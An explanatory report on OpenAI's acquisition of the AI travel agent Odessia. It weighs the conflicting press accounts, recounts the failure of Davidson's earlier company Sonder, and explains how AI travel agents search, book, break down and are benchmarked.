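# OpenAI's acquisition of the AI travel agent Odessia

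## What was announced and what is known about the deal

Odessia was an AI travel agent that planned trips in conversation with customers and could also book them. Francis Davidson, who had earlier co-founded the short-term rental company Sonder, started it and built it with a team of eight or nine people. On 10 November 2026, Davidson announced that OpenAI had acquired Odessia and that he was joining OpenAI to work on the future of travel. Neither side disclosed the price. The service closed as part of the deal, about five months after its first public preview.

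An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions with tools, such as searching fares or filling in a form, to reach a goal that a person sets. An AI travel agent does this for trips, from the first idea to the booking. Its work is close to that of an online travel agency, a company such as Expedia or Booking.com that sells other firms' rooms and flights online and keeps part of the price.

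Early coverage treated the deal as a likely acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. OpenAI had done this before with Convogo, whose software helped coaches and consultants with leadership assessments. *OpenAI Acquires Team Behind AI Assessment Platform Convogo* (Bowden, 2026) reported that OpenAI hired Convogo's three founders in January 2026 but did not acquire its intellectual property or technology.

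### What each side said

Nearly everything publicly known about the deal comes from Davidson, who announced it on X and LinkedIn. Vicini (2026), in *OpenAI acquisisce Odessia, l'adv basata sulla Ai*, translated long passages of the X post for the Italian travel trade. In them Davidson says that he founded Odessia less than a year earlier to build the best AI travel agent on the market, and that he thinks he succeeded. As evidence, he cites tens of thousands of early users who planned trips over the summer at a rate of more than $60 million a year. The figure is his own and measures planned travel, not revenue. He thanked his team, his investors and the "many" travel partners for trusting a startup before its launch, and promised more details about the future soon. Much of the rest of the post is about how he used AI agents to build the company.

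When the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit asked Odessia for comment, the company only referred it to Davidson's post, according to Riehl (2026) in *OpenAI acquires Sonder co-founder’s new travel tech company Odessia*. OpenAI had made no announcement and did not reply to BetaKit that day. The American technology news site TechCrunch also got no answer at first, according to 張 (2026) in *AI巨頭跨足旅遊業！OpenAI收購Sonder創辦人旗下新創Odessia*, a report on the Taiwanese news site Yam.

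An OpenAI spokesperson then gave TechCrunch a statement, which Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI купує Odessia*, relayed in Ukrainian on 12 November. The spokesperson welcomed Davidson, described him as a proven founder who had built several businesses to help people travel, and was glad he had chosen to build with OpenAI. Asked about travel products, the spokesperson named none, but said that 1.2 billion people turn to ChatGPT every week for help with everyday tasks, such as understanding their health, deciding what to cook, drawing up a budget or planning a trip, and that OpenAI sees a real opportunity to make that help more useful. The spokesperson did not specify how many of those people plan trips.

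According to Сизов, the spokesperson confirmed only a hire, and the quoted remarks are about Davidson and never mention Odessia. The claim that OpenAI bought the company therefore rests on Davidson's post and a notice that replaced Odessia's website. There is no good reason to doubt the claim, since OpenAI could have corrected Davidson and instead congratulated him. But "acquired" could mean that OpenAI bought the whole company, bought some of its assets, or did little more than make job offers and pay investors. Nobody has explained which of these happened.

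One report, 林's (2026) *OpenAI 收購 Odessia 拓展旅遊 AI 版圖 線上旅遊股受震盪*, credits OpenAI with announcing the deal. It is a digest of foreign coverage that also appeared on Yam. Riehl and 張 both write that OpenAI had not announced the deal, and Riehl had asked OpenAI, so 林's wording is probably imprecise.

林 also reports the stock market's reaction. During trading on 10 November, shares in Expedia fell by as much as 5% and those of Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, by as much as 3%. Airbnb's loss widened to about 3.5%. 林 attributes the falls to the Odessia news, and the timing fits, but the Expedia and Booking figures are the day's lows, and Airbnb's shares were already down before their loss widened. If the deal did move the shares, investors were reacting to the prospect of OpenAI selling travel, since Odessia alone was far too small to threaten Expedia.

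### From Sonder to the sale

The dates run as follows.

- June 2025: Davidson steps down as chief executive of Sonder after seeing through an integration deal with the hotel group Marriott. Riehl recalls him saying at the time that he wanted to reflect and explore new ideas. Sonder collapsed that November.
- Later in 2025: Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, decides to back him.
- Early June 2026: Odessia opens to the public as a preview, and Davidson announces that it has raised $6 million in a round that Sequoia led.
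- 14 October 2026: Odessia relaunches publicly. 張 is the source for this date.
- 10 November 2026: Davidson announces the sale to OpenAI. Odessia's website now carries only a notice of the acquisition and of the end of the service.

Sequoia Capital decided to back Davidson before he had settled on travel, and its website dates the partnership to 2025 and Odessia's founding to 2026. Davidson told Skift in *After Sonder’s Collapse, Francis Davidson Returns With an AI Travel Agent* that he had a close friend who was a partner at the firm, and that he went to Sequoia to think through what to do next. He evidently arrived with a different idea. According to *sequoia just backed a solo founder*, published by Solo Founders, a newsletter for people who start companies alone, Sequoia told him, "We think you're great and we want to back you", but said the idea needed work. The firm pointed out that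 he knew consumer businesses well and that travel was about to change, and suggested he look there.

This makes it hard to tell when Odessia received its funding. 張 places it in mid-2026 and marvels that Odessia went from raising venture capital to a sale within months. Davidson announced the round in June, but Sequoia had committed to him the year before, and he has not said when the $6 million arrived.

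The June launch got a mixed reception. PhocusWire, a travel technology publication, counted tens of trip-planning startups already competing, and a co-founder of one of them, Mindtrip, commented that Odessia "looks familiar". Davidson's funding post on LinkedIn drew more than 1,000 reactions and nearly 200 comments, a mix of congratulations and other responses. The post included a video of about three and a half minutes in which he planned a holiday in Mexico City and said he could now book it in one click, but the video ended before he did so. Several people asked what would protect Odessia from competitors, and Davidson replied to one, "Being the best product to plan and book trips."

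Odessia launched in June as a preview and invited users to send feedback, according to ShortTermRentalz's *Sonder co-founder Davidson launches AI travel agent Odessia*. A special programme of more than 2,000 luxury hotels was still "coming soon". The June version may have been a trial and the October version the finished product, which could explain why Odessia launched a second time. Going by the date 張 gives, the relaunched service lasted 27 days.

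The relaunch also suggests that the team had not been planning a sale for long, or at least kept working as though none was planned, since a company that expects to close in four weeks has little reason to relaunch. But acquisition talks can start and finish quickly, and founders often carry on as normal while they negotiate. Neither Davidson nor OpenAI has disclosed when the talks began or who approached whom.

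### Where the reports disagree

Several basic facts about Odessia differ from one article to the next. Most of the differences have a dull explanation.

The sources indicate that work on Odessia began around the end of 2025. 林 writes that Davidson founded the company about five months before the sale, but this mistakes the launch for the founding. Сизов, following TechCrunch, describes a year-old company that *launched* its agent about five months before the sale, which matches the gap between the June preview and November. Davidson's own phrase is "less than a year ago", and Sequoia Capital gives 2026 as the founding year. Skift describes Davidson as having spent the roughly six months between Sonder's collapse and the June launch building the product.

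Skift reported in June that Davidson built the product "with a team of eight", and 張 put the team at nine people in November. Skift's figure may not include Davidson, or Odessia may have hired somebody over the summer. Davidson was the only founder.

It is less clear where those people worked. Skift puts the team in San Francisco. Riehl looked up Odessia's employees on LinkedIn and found that most were in Québec and had also worked at Sonder, which began in Montréal. LinkedIn profiles go out of date, and people can list a home city while working elsewhere, so both accounts may be roughly right. The link to Sonder is more useful because, if it holds, Davidson mostly brought along people who had already worked with him in travel rather than assembling a new group of AI specialists.

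In every account, Sequoia led a $6 million round, but 張 calls it "seed" and Сизов calls it "pre-seed". The industry uses both terms loosely for a startup's earliest outside funding. Pre-seed usually means that investors put in money before there was much of a product to look at, and seed that they did so somewhat later. Davidson used neither term in the post that PhocusWire quotes: "We raised $6M led by Sequoia to build the future of travel." "Pre-seed" fits better, since Sequoia backed him before he had settled on an idea.

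The most important disagreement between the sources is about Booking.com, Expedia and the travel search site KAYAK. 張 describes all three as partners or customers of Odessia, which would mean OpenAI bought a company with commercial ties to the biggest names in online travel. Сизов uses nearly the same phrase but describes them as customers or partners of OpenAI.

Сизов's version is almost certainly correct. 林 independently writes that OpenAI worked with Booking.com and Expedia from October 2025, before Odessia existed, to bring their services into ChatGPT. AltexSoft's *ChatGPT Turns into a Travel Hub with Expedia and Booking.com Integrations* identifies the same two companies as the first travel brands to connect their services to ChatGPT. Сизов is the only source for KAYAK, but no other account ties KAYAK to Odessia. 張, or a source that 張 used, seems to have applied a sentence about OpenAI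 to Odessia.

Davidson thanked Odessia's travel partners, and the company would have needed suppliers to show customers real rooms and flights. He did not name the partners in the passages that Vicini translated, and nothing else in the coverage of the sale identifies them.

### What remains undisclosed

The price is not known. It can't be inferred from the $6 million Odessia raised, because what a buyer pays for a company has no fixed relation to what investors put into it. It is also not known whether OpenAI paid in cash, in its own shares, or through pay packages for the people it hired. OpenAI may never have to disclose any of this. 張 puts OpenAI's valuation at $1.25 trillion in a funding round then under way, and almost any plausible price for a nine-person startup would be negligible by comparison.

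Which employees moved is also unknown. Davidson wrote only that he himself would be joining OpenAI, and the spokesperson welcomed only him. Riehl could not establish whether anyone else was going. In the Convogo deal, by contrast, Bowden could name all three people who were joining. The Odessia deal could be an acqui-hire of one person, but that would be a strange use of the word when there was a whole team to hire.

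張 assumes that OpenAI obtained a working travel agent and a licence to make real bookings, along with an experienced founder. The licence is Odessia's accreditation with the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, which 張 reports that the company held. But neither OpenAI nor Davidson has confirmed that OpenAI acquired any code, licence or supplier contract. 張 also writes that it is unclear whether Odessia will continue as a separate product, become part of ChatGPT or serve as the base for something larger. Continuing as a separate product is hard to reconcile with the closure that the same article reports.

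By Davidson's count, tens of thousands of people used Odessia, which was meant to learn their preferences. Those who booked would have had to supply travellers' names and some means of payment. In June, Martijn van der Voort, a director of another AI travel company, asked in a comment on Davidson's video whether Odessia stored card details and how it processed payments. PhocusWire printed the questions without a reply from Davidson. Since November, customers have also had reason to ask whether OpenAI now holds these records and may use them.

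Anyone who had booked a trip for after 10 November faced a more immediate problem, because travellers who buy through an intermediary often have to go back to it for a refund or a new date. Riehl found nothing for these customers on Odessia's website beyond the news that the company had a new owner and the service was no longer available. There may have been very few of them, because the $60 million covers trips that users planned, and Davidson gave no figure for trips they booked.

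## The founder's earlier company, Sonder, and why it failed

Sonder leased apartments and whole buildings from owners for years at a time, furnished them, and rented them to travellers by the night. Davidson ran the company until five months before it went bankrupt. OpenAI's description of him as a proven founder is based mostly on his record at Sonder.

### How the business worked

Sonder's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes its business model. Sonder leased units from property owners, usually at a fixed rent for an initial four to seven years. Owners often gave it a rent-free period at the start and paid part of the cost of furnishing. Sonder then decorated the units and listed them on its own website and app and with online travel agencies. In 2024 about half its revenue came through Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia, which charged it a percentage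 of each stay. Guests let themselves in with the app instead of checking in at a front desk, and local teams cleaned the units and handled problems.

Sonder owed the rent whether or not anyone slept in the room. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose it rents one apartment for $2,400 a month and lets it for $150 a night. Each night sold costs $30 in cleaning and commission, which leaves $120 towards the rent. In a 30-day month the sums come out like this:

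| Occupancy | Nights sold | Left after cleaning and commission | Rent | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | $2,880 | $2,400 | +$480 |
| 60% | 18 | $2,160 | $2,400 | −$240 |
| 30% | 9 | $1,080 | $2,400 | −$1,320 |

The apartment breaks even at 20 nights. Losing a quarter of the bookings turns a decent profit into a loss, and a price cut can do the same. At $120 a night, the apartment loses $240 even when it is 80% full. A company that managed the same apartment for its owner, for a tenth of the revenue, would owe no rent. It would collect only $360 in the good month, but it would still collect $135 in the worst one.

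Sonder knew about this danger. Many of its leases gave it partial relief from rent in a recession.

### From student sublets to the stock market

In 2012, while studying philosophy and economics at McGill University, Davidson decided to sublet his apartment for the summer. This grew into a business whose first listings included classmates' apartments (Ritter, 2020, *A home away from home*, a profile for the university's magazine). His co-founders were Lucas Pellan and Martin Pecard, and the company was originally called Flatbook (BetaKit, *Sonder co-founder Francis Davidson departs after seeing through Marriott deal*). By 2014 it was taking in hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Davidson noticed that he had not been to class in two months. He left McGill a few credits short of a degree.

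The same year, he and Pellan rented an apartment in San Francisco and found half-eaten food in the fridge and dog hair on the furniture. They moved to a hotel, which was dull but clean. Sonder was meant to combine the character of a home with the reliability of a hotel. The company dates its launch to that year.

Sonder grew very fast. Its revenue went from nothing to $143 million by 2019, Davidson wrote in a farewell post quoted in Business Insider's *Sonder cofounder said pulling off Marriott deal was the 'hardest thing'* (2025). That year Sonder signed nearly 10,000 units, which it expected to bring in another half a billion dollars a year once they opened. Investors put in $210 million that summer and valued the company at more than $1 billion.

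When the pandemic hit, "revenues collapsed overnight, burn shot up," Davidson wrote. The recession clauses in the leases helped less than he had hoped, because the downturn was far worse than anything in the historical data he had planned around. Several companies with similar models, including Lyric, Stay Alfred and Domio, failed because they could not cover their rent, according to the research firm Sacra. Sonder survived the pandemic, which counts in Davidson's favour.

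In January 2022 Sonder went public by merging with Gores Metropoulos II, a Nasdaq-listed shell company. Such shells, called SPACs, raise money from investors and then look for a private business to merge with. The deal valued Sonder at $1.9 billion, but Davidson said it brought in about $400 million less than planned. The Real Deal (2025), a property news outlet, reported that Sonder's market value was down to $29 million by August 2024.

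Sonder laid off staff almost every year. PhocusWire reported cuts of 22% of the workforce in 2022 and 17% in 2024, and Sonder's annual report lists further rounds in March 2023 and April 2025.

Sonder's bookkeeping was also poor. The company acknowledged that it had restated earlier accounts and found material weaknesses in its financial controls. Glancy Law alleges that Sonder made material errors in valuing its leases in its accounts for 2022 and the first three quarters of 2023, though the firm isn't a neutral source because it is recruiting shareholders for a lawsuit. In spring 2025, with Davidson still chief executive, Nasdaq sent Sonder two notices for filing its reports late.

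### What the accounts show

Sonder had revenue of $143 million in 2019, before the pandemic, and its audited accounts confirm more than $600 million in each of its last two full years. Reports of the company's size under Davidson differ because they use different years. Сизов, following TechCrunch, gives the 2019 figure, while Serviced Apartment News' *Sonder CEO Davidson steps down as Marriott deal completes* gives the later one.

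| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $602.1 million | $621.3 million |
| Operating costs | $880.1 million | $803.9 million |
| Net loss | $295.7 million | $224.1 million |
| Cash used in operations | $110.9 million | $129.2 million |
| Units open at year end | 12,200 | 9,900 |

So the peak was about $621 million, in 2024, and Sonder was losing money heavily when it got there.

At the end of that year, Sonder owed $272.7 million in rent over the following twelve months and about $1.3 billion after that. It had also signed leases worth another $625.2 million that had not yet begun. It had $20.8 million in cash free to spend.

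Sonder would have lost money in 2024 even if it had filled every room every night at its average price. Guests filled 81% of the available nights that year, at an average of $196 a night. At that price, full occupancy would have brought in about $768 million, less than the company's $804 million in operating costs. Those costs included about $42 million in write-downs, special legal fees and other items that Sonder treated as one-offs. Without them, the company would have roughly broken even at full occupancy, before paying $34 million in interest.

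Rent came to about $302 million, less than half of Sonder's costs. Much of the remainder went on staff, cleaning, furnishings, commissions and head office. The lease model made Sonder fragile, but by 2024 its operations as a whole also cost too much for what guests were paying.

### The Marriott agreement

In August 2024 Sonder signed a 20-year licensing agreement with Marriott International. Sonder's units would appear on Marriott's website and app as "Sonder by Marriott Bonvoy", guests could earn and spend Marriott loyalty points on them, and Sonder would pay Marriott royalties. Marriott paid Sonder $15 million in two equal installments, the second in April 2025. Sonder announced the agreement together with about $146 million in additional liquidity from investors, and its shares more than doubled.

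Marriott wanted Sonder's rooms, which Hotel Dive puts at more than 9,000 existing and about 1,500 planned. Large hotel groups are under constant pressure from investors to report growth. CoStar News' *Wall Street pressure for growth spurred Marriott to overlook visible risks* (2025) links the deal to this pressure and points out that years of public filings had already shown Sonder's trouble with cash and profits.

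Sonder wanted the Marriott deal to bring in more guests at a lower cost per booking. But before Marriott could sell Sonder apartments directly, the two companies had to connect their booking systems, so that Marriott's would have current availability and prices and Sonder's would receive the reservations. This took until June 2025. From October 2024, Marriott's website showed Sonder properties but sent people to Sonder's own site to book. Sonder described the resulting business in 2024 as nominal.

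A critic on the trade site 4Hoteliers blames Sonder's failure on its decision to build its own property management software, which tracks rooms and reservations, instead of buying a system that already connected to the big chains. Davidson described the work as "nearly a year of replatforming our technology", which suggests that the job was at least as large as the critic implies.

Sonder was running out of money. In April 2025 it sold $18 million in new preferred shares, one group of lenders wrote off 15% of what Sonder owed them, and its bank cut its credit line from $60 million to $35 million. In June Davidson announced that the integration was complete, and he resigned the same week. Janice Sears, who chaired the board, became interim chief executive. In July the company and its auditor said there was substantial doubt that it could survive another year.

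### The bankruptcy and the guests

Sonder survived four more months. *Sonder Holdings Files for Chapter 7 Bankruptcy Proceedings* (Silver, 2025) dates Marriott's notice of termination to 7 November. Marriott announced the termination on 9 November, citing "Sonder's default", and Sonder announced the next day that it was shutting down. On 14 November it filed in Delaware for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the remaining assets and the business does not continue.

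Sonder's petition listed assets of between $1 billion and $10 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Joins Marriott in Getting Caught Up in Sonder Collapse* (2025) reported. Creditors could probably share much less than that, because about $1 billion of the $1.1 billion in assets on its last annual balance sheet was the accounting value of its right to occupy buildings it did not own.

Sonder and Marriott blamed each other. Sonder attributed its severe financial constraints partly to "prolonged challenges" in joining its systems and booking arrangements to Marriott's. Marriott rejected this in a statement to Hotel Investment Today (*Sonder initiates Chapter 7 liquidation*), saying that Sonder ran its own properties and made its own decisions. Marriott alleged in court that Sonder had threatened to shut down its systems and lock out thousands of guests unless Marriott paid for the closure,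 according to Particle News' *Marriott Accuses Sonder of Endangering Guests as Rental Firm Enters Chapter 7*. Marriott did pay for some urgent short-term obligations the day before it ended the agreement.

Slow integration with Marriott probably hurt Sonder, which had counted on Marriott's customers arriving sooner. But Sonder was losing more than $200 million a year, which left it very little time to wait, and Marriott had not caused those losses.

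Guests found out in the middle of their stays that Marriott had cut ties with Sonder. *Marriott abruptly cut ties with Sonder, leaving thousands of hotel guests stranded* (Lake, 2025) begins with a couple partway through two weeks in New York. Marriott told guests to leave, and some found that their digital keys had stopped working, according to Hospitality Today's *Marriott’s overlooked warning signs in its partnership with Sonder*. Others came back to find their belongings in bags. Hospitality Net's *Travel, trust and growth* (2025), an opinion piece by the head of a house-sitting company, adds that some guests seeking refunds had to go to their banks and card companies because the brand they had booked with would not help.

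### Davidson's explanation and the critics'

Davidson told Business Insider that the collapse was "just shocking" because everyone had felt good about the company's momentum when he left in June. It's hard to see why he was so surprised, since the April rescue happened while he was in charge and he had called himself a "turnaround CEO". Hotel Dive found that people in the industry were shocked by the speed of the shutdown but not by the failure itself.

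In his farewell post, the founder explains the failure more fully and points to the pandemic and the stock market. Sonder listed just as investors lost interest in companies without profits, so it raised too little. Its share price then fell, which made raising more money expensive, because selling new shares cheaply leaves existing owners with a much smaller part of the company. Investors expected this and sold, which pushed the price down further.

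Roman Pedan, the founder of Kasa, blames Sonder's earlier growth. In HOTELS Magazine's *How the demise of Sonder shared commonality with WeWork*, he compares it to WeWork, which also took long leases and rented out the space for short periods. He argues that venture investors gave Sonder more money the faster it grew, and it grew by signing leases. The easiest way to sign leases quickly is to offer higher rent, which made each new building less likely to make money. Nobody had to face this problem until the investors stopped providing money.

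Pedan is a competitor whose company, Kasa, manages apartments without leasing them and has taken over several former Sonder properties. Sonder's failure therefore helps him promote his model, though he also says that Sonder's team acted with integrity. The accounts still support the argument about rents. Sonder began renegotiating with its landlords in November 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had negotiated exits or lower rents at about 110 buildings with 4,500 units, more than a quarter of all the units it had open or planned at the end of 2023.

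Sonder's overheads were also high for its size. Its general and administrative costs in 2022 were about $237 million, compared with $382 million at Hilton, which was more than 100 times larger, according to Commercial Observer's *Sonder’s Collapse Shows What Hospitality’s Future Really Requires*. Sonder cut these costs to $123 million by 2024, and Davidson conceded when he left that the company could be "so much leaner and more effective" than he had thought possible.

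Davidson's account explains why Sonder could not find the money to cover its losses, but not why those losses were still so large in 2024, when travel had recovered and the rooms were mostly full. The critics are more convincing on that point. The decisions they criticise, to sign so many leases and to build such a large organisation around them, were made while Davidson was in charge. But he also built a brand that travellers liked and kept it alive through a crisis that put its closest rivals out of business.

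### The name and the next company

In July 2026, after Sonder had gone out of business, a Québec court approved the sale of its name, more than 50 trademark registrations and more than 70 web domains to TravelAI, a Vancouver company. In *A new chapter. Not a new listing*, TravelAI stresses that it bought no properties, leases, staff or customer records, and it refers people with old reservations to the bankruptcy trustee or their payment provider. Sonder.com is now an AI-powered guide to city stays, and partners handle the bookings.

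TravelAI's chief executive, John Lyotier, would not tell Hotel Dive the price. He said people were still searching for Sonder, and cited the $84 million Sonder spent on sales and marketing in 2024 as a sign of the name's value. That overstates its value, because the figure includes commissions to online travel agencies and sales staff's wages.

By then Davidson was running his own AI travel business. He told Skift that he was happy to have "just a blank new slate", and Odessia does seem to avoid what Sonder got wrong. It had no leases and hardly any physical presence, so the hotel bore the loss when a room was empty. It employed eight or nine people, while Sonder had employed more than 1,400. Sonder had also paid online travel agencies to send it guests, whereas Odessia did the work of such an agency itself. But an agency keeps only a small share of what the traveller pays, so Odessia would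 have needed to sell far more travel than Sonder did to bring in the same revenue.

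## How Odessia planned and booked a trip

Odessia combined a chat assistant with a travel shop. A customer described a trip in ordinary words and chose from the flights, hotels and activities Odessia returned. According to Davidson, the customer could then pay for everything in the same place. 張 adds that Odessia aimed to handle trips with several stops, while most AI travel tools suggested destinations and left the booking to the user.

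In remarks that ShortTermRentalz published at the launch, Davidson said that personal AI assistants had no connection to "real rates and availability" and that they replied with a lot of text, although travel planning is "a very visual thing". He wanted an agent that knew the customer's preferences, compared prices, and showed the options on a map with pictures.

### The Mexico City demonstration

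The best public example of Odessia is Davidson's video about Mexico City, but no public source, including the video, shows a booking being confirmed. The table therefore separates what PhocusWire saw in the video, what Davidson said about the product, and what can be inferred from how travel sites usually work.

| Step | What happened, or probably would have | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Davidson planned a holiday in Mexico City, and Odessia made suggestions based on his preferences | Video |
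| Search | Odessia looked up current prices and availability | Davidson's description |
| Options | Activities, hotels and flights appeared, with time slots | Video |
| Display | A map and images helped the customer compare them | Davidson's description |
| Selection | Davidson added the items he wanted to his trip | Video |
| Price check | Odessia confirmed with each supplier that the price still held | Inferred |
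| Payment | One click paid for the trip | Davidson's claim about the click; the payment itself is inferred |
| Confirmation | Each supplier returned a booking reference | Inferred |
| Calendar | Davidson could export the itinerary to his own calendar and share it | Video |

The calendar export worked on the plan, so a customer may not have needed to book anything first.

An airline needs each passenger's full name and date of birth, and a hotel needs a guest's name and usually a card. The customer also has to accept the cancellation terms. One click is enough to book a trip only if the service already has these details, so Martijn van der Voort's question about stored cards was relevant. A first-time customer would probably have had to fill in some forms.

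### The language model and its tools

An agent like Odessia is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The model can interpret "somewhere walkable, nothing too fancy" as a description of a hotel, but it has no data on tonight's room prices in Mexico City because its training ended months earlier. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are ordinary programs that fetch information or carry out an action when the model calls them.

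No source names the model Odessia used or describes its tools, but in most agents of this kind a hotel search runs roughly like this:

1. A customer writes that she and a friend want four nights in Mexico City in October, in a walkable area, for under $200 a night.
2. The model turns this into a structured request, with separate fields for the city, the dates, the number of guests and the maximum price. If she gave no exact dates, it first asks for them.
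3. Ordinary software checks that the request is complete and sends it to a hotel supplier.
4. The supplier's system returns a list of rooms with prices, photographs, map coordinates and cancellation terms.
5. The model picks a few that suit her and explains the choice. The app draws the map from the coordinates.
6. She replies that she would like somewhere quieter, and the search runs again with that added.

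Odessia's team built the agent with software from LangChain, which makes tools for developing AI agents. Davidson credited LangChain with speeding up the work. *什么是 Odessia*, a page on the AI news site traeai, lists the products used as LangGraph and LangSmith. The page summarises LangChain's post congratulating Odessia on its launch, and carries a warning that its AI-generated text may contain errors. The product names are probably right, because these are LangChain's main products for this kind of work.

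LangGraph controls the order of an agent's steps. A developer defines the job as a graph. Each node is a step, such as searching for hotels, and each connection shows which step can come next. A shared record of the dates, budget and choices so far passes from node to node. The developer can let the model choose the next step at some points and fix it at others. For a travel agent, an obvious fixed rule is that the customer must approve a booking before payment.

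LangSmith records each step the agent takes, including what the model received, which tool it called and what the tool returned. If a customer ends up with a hotel for the wrong weekend, a developer can check the record to see whether the model misread the date or the supplier's system returned the wrong one. The team can also rerun old requests after changing the agent to check that it still handles them properly.

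Odessia's graph is not public, but LangChain's *How DocentPro Built a Multi-Agent Travel Companion with LangGraph* (2025) describes another company's travel planner. DocentPro has separate agents for attractions, restaurants, hotels and activities. The restaurant agent suggests meals for a day's itinerary and also helps users who only want somewhere to eat nearby.

DocentPro found that language models were good at suggesting places but poor at arranging them, and their itineraries often sent people back and forth across a region in one day. To prevent this, it groups nearby sights using k-means clustering, an old statistical method that doesn't involve a language model. The program places a chosen number of provisional centres on the map and assigns each sight to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its sights and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.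 In Mexico City, this would tend to group the Frida Kahlo museum with other places in the south and the cathedral with the rest of the old centre. Another program then reorders the stops to shorten the route, and a filter removes places that have closed or that the model made up.

Odessia may have solved these problems differently. But the video showed activities with time slots, and such a plan is only useful if a traveller can get from each activity to the next on time.

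### Where the flights and rooms came from

An AI travel agent needs inventory, meaning seats and rooms it can sell. One source is a global distribution system, a network through which travel sellers see and book live airline and hotel inventory. The three major systems are Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport. They grew out of airline reservation systems and still serve many ordinary travel agencies.

To book a flight this way, the agency first searches for the route and dates. The system combines the airlines' schedules, their fares and the number of seats left at each fare. The agency then asks for a firm price on one combination and creates a booking record with the passengers' names. That record only reserves the seats, and somebody has to issue a ticket, usually within a time limit, or the airline cancels them.

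Travel startups can also get inventory through direct connections to some airlines, from wholesalers that sell hotel rooms in bulk, and from large online travel agencies that let smaller companies sell from their stock. Most startups use several of these at once. The coverage of Odessia does not show whether its travel partners included a global distribution system. Its competitor Mindtrip has been more open, announcing a partnership with Sabre and PayPal to sell travel in chat.

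Airlines also have to trust the agencies that take money for their tickets, so the International Air Transport Association (IATA) checks agencies' finances, among other things, before accrediting them. In most countries, an accredited agency can issue tickets for many airlines and pay them all through IATA's Billing and Settlement Plan. The agency makes one regular payment, which the plan divides among the airlines. IATA's *Taking the Complexity Out of Global Travel*, an interview with a senior manager at Expedia Group, describes the plan as a standard financial framework that even a company of Expedia's size relies on.

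IATA also gives identification codes to sellers that do not issue tickets. Hotels, cruise lines and other suppliers use these codes to recognise agencies and pay their commissions. In the United States, a separate body, the Airlines Reporting Corporation, accredits agencies to issue tickets and handles the payments. An American agency can therefore have an IATA number without being able to issue tickets.

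張 reports that Odessia held an IATA travel agency licence and could therefore process orders itself, without sending users to another site. This is plausible, since a company selling flights and hotels would have good reason to apply. But 張 does not specify the type of accreditation or the country, and it is unclear whether Odessia was mainly based in San Francisco or Québec. The launch articles in PhocusWire and ShortTermRentalz do not mention accreditation, nor does Sequoia Capital's profile of the company. 張 also seems to have mistaken OpenAI's partners for Odessia's in the same article, so the claim needs a second source.

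張's conclusion is too strong in any case. Accreditation does not supply inventory or process a customer's card, and an agency can sell flights without it by having an accredited company issue the tickets. Odessia could have kept its customers on its own site with or without accreditation.

### The luxury hotel collection

Odessia also planned a collection of more than 2,000 luxury hotels and resorts called the Odessia Collection. According to its website, guests who booked these hotels would get "VIP treatment", such as room upgrades, hotel credit, and early check-in or late check-out. Nothing published after the June launch shows that the collection opened before the service closed.

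Boutique Hotel News' *AI changes travel discovery* called the collection "an early move to bypass the OTA interface entirely" (an OTA is an online travel agency). The editor thought this could help or hurt independent hotels, depending on the commission they paid and how well their listings suited the algorithms behind AI travel agents. For hotels, though, Odessia would still have been an intermediary.

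Odessia probably planned to join an existing programme, since a team of eight could hardly have negotiated with 2,000 hotels one at a time in six months. Luxury hotels have long offered upgrades, credits and flexible hours to guests who book through selected travel agencies, and networks of agencies negotiate these terms for all their members. Through such a network, Odessia's customers would have got the same benefits as the customers of every other member agency.

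The collection still made sense for an AI travel agent. Hotels often charge the same nightly rate wherever a customer books, so comparing prices may save nothing. A free breakfast or late check-out gives the customer a reason to book through the agent instead of using it to find a hotel and then booking elsewhere.

### Where such agents fail

Checking thousands of hotels for every search is slow and expensive, so travel sites often store recent results and check the price again only when somebody wants to book. A room that appeared at $180 may then cost $210. Davidson said that Odessia used live rates, which reduces the problem, but a price can still change between the search and the payment.

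Conversation makes outdated prices a bigger problem. A customer may ask about a hotel on Monday and come back on Thursday, when Monday's price is still in the chat and the model can easily repeat it as though it were current. A careful developer has the software insert the latest price, so that the model never writes the number, and ask the customer to approve any increase before paying.

Customers also make conflicting requests. Suppose two friends have $1,600 for non-stop flights to Mexico City and four nights in a hotel with a pool. The flights cost $450 each, which leaves $700, or $175 a night. If the cheapest suitable hotel costs $220 a night, the trip comes to $1,780. A good agent would tell them that they are $180 over budget and suggest dropping the pool, accepting a stopover or raising the budget. A poor one might choose a hotel without a pool and not tell them, or get the total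 wrong. Ordinary software can do the addition, but someone has to decide in advance that it should check every plan.

A trip booked with one click may be several purchases from different companies, and one can fail after another has gone through. If the flight is booked and the hotel then turns out to be full, the customer has a ticket and nowhere to stay. The usual precaution is to start with the bookings the customer can cancel and leave the non-refundable ones until last.

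Trips also go wrong after booking. If an airline moves a flight to the next day, the traveller may lose the first hotel night and miss a museum slot. Each supplier has its own rules for changes and refunds, and the calendar may still show the old flight. Fixing these problems takes far more work than booking the trip.

The launch coverage leaves out booking and payment details that Odessia's customers would have wanted and that Google has published for its own service. Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* explains that a customer who books a hotel in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, picks a room type, reviews the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. The hotel or booking site handles customer service and is the merchant of record, the company that legally takes the payment and is responsible for refunds and disputes.

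### How well agents handle airline customers

Odessia published no test results, but researchers have tested language models on similar work. Barres, Dong, Ray and colleagues introduced one widely used test, τ²-bench, in 2025. Its airline section contains 50 tasks in which a customer, played by a second language model, wants to book, change or cancel a flight, or asks for compensation. The agent can look up and alter records in a mock airline database and must follow a written policy.

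When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent fails the task if it refunds a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable, however polite it was, or if it refuses a valid request.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model completed 56% of the airline tasks in the original paper, compared with 74% of similar tasks for a shop. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model completed 70% of the airline tasks. If failures were random, an agent with that score would serve four customers in a row correctly about 24% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores probably understate what Odessia could have achieved a year later.

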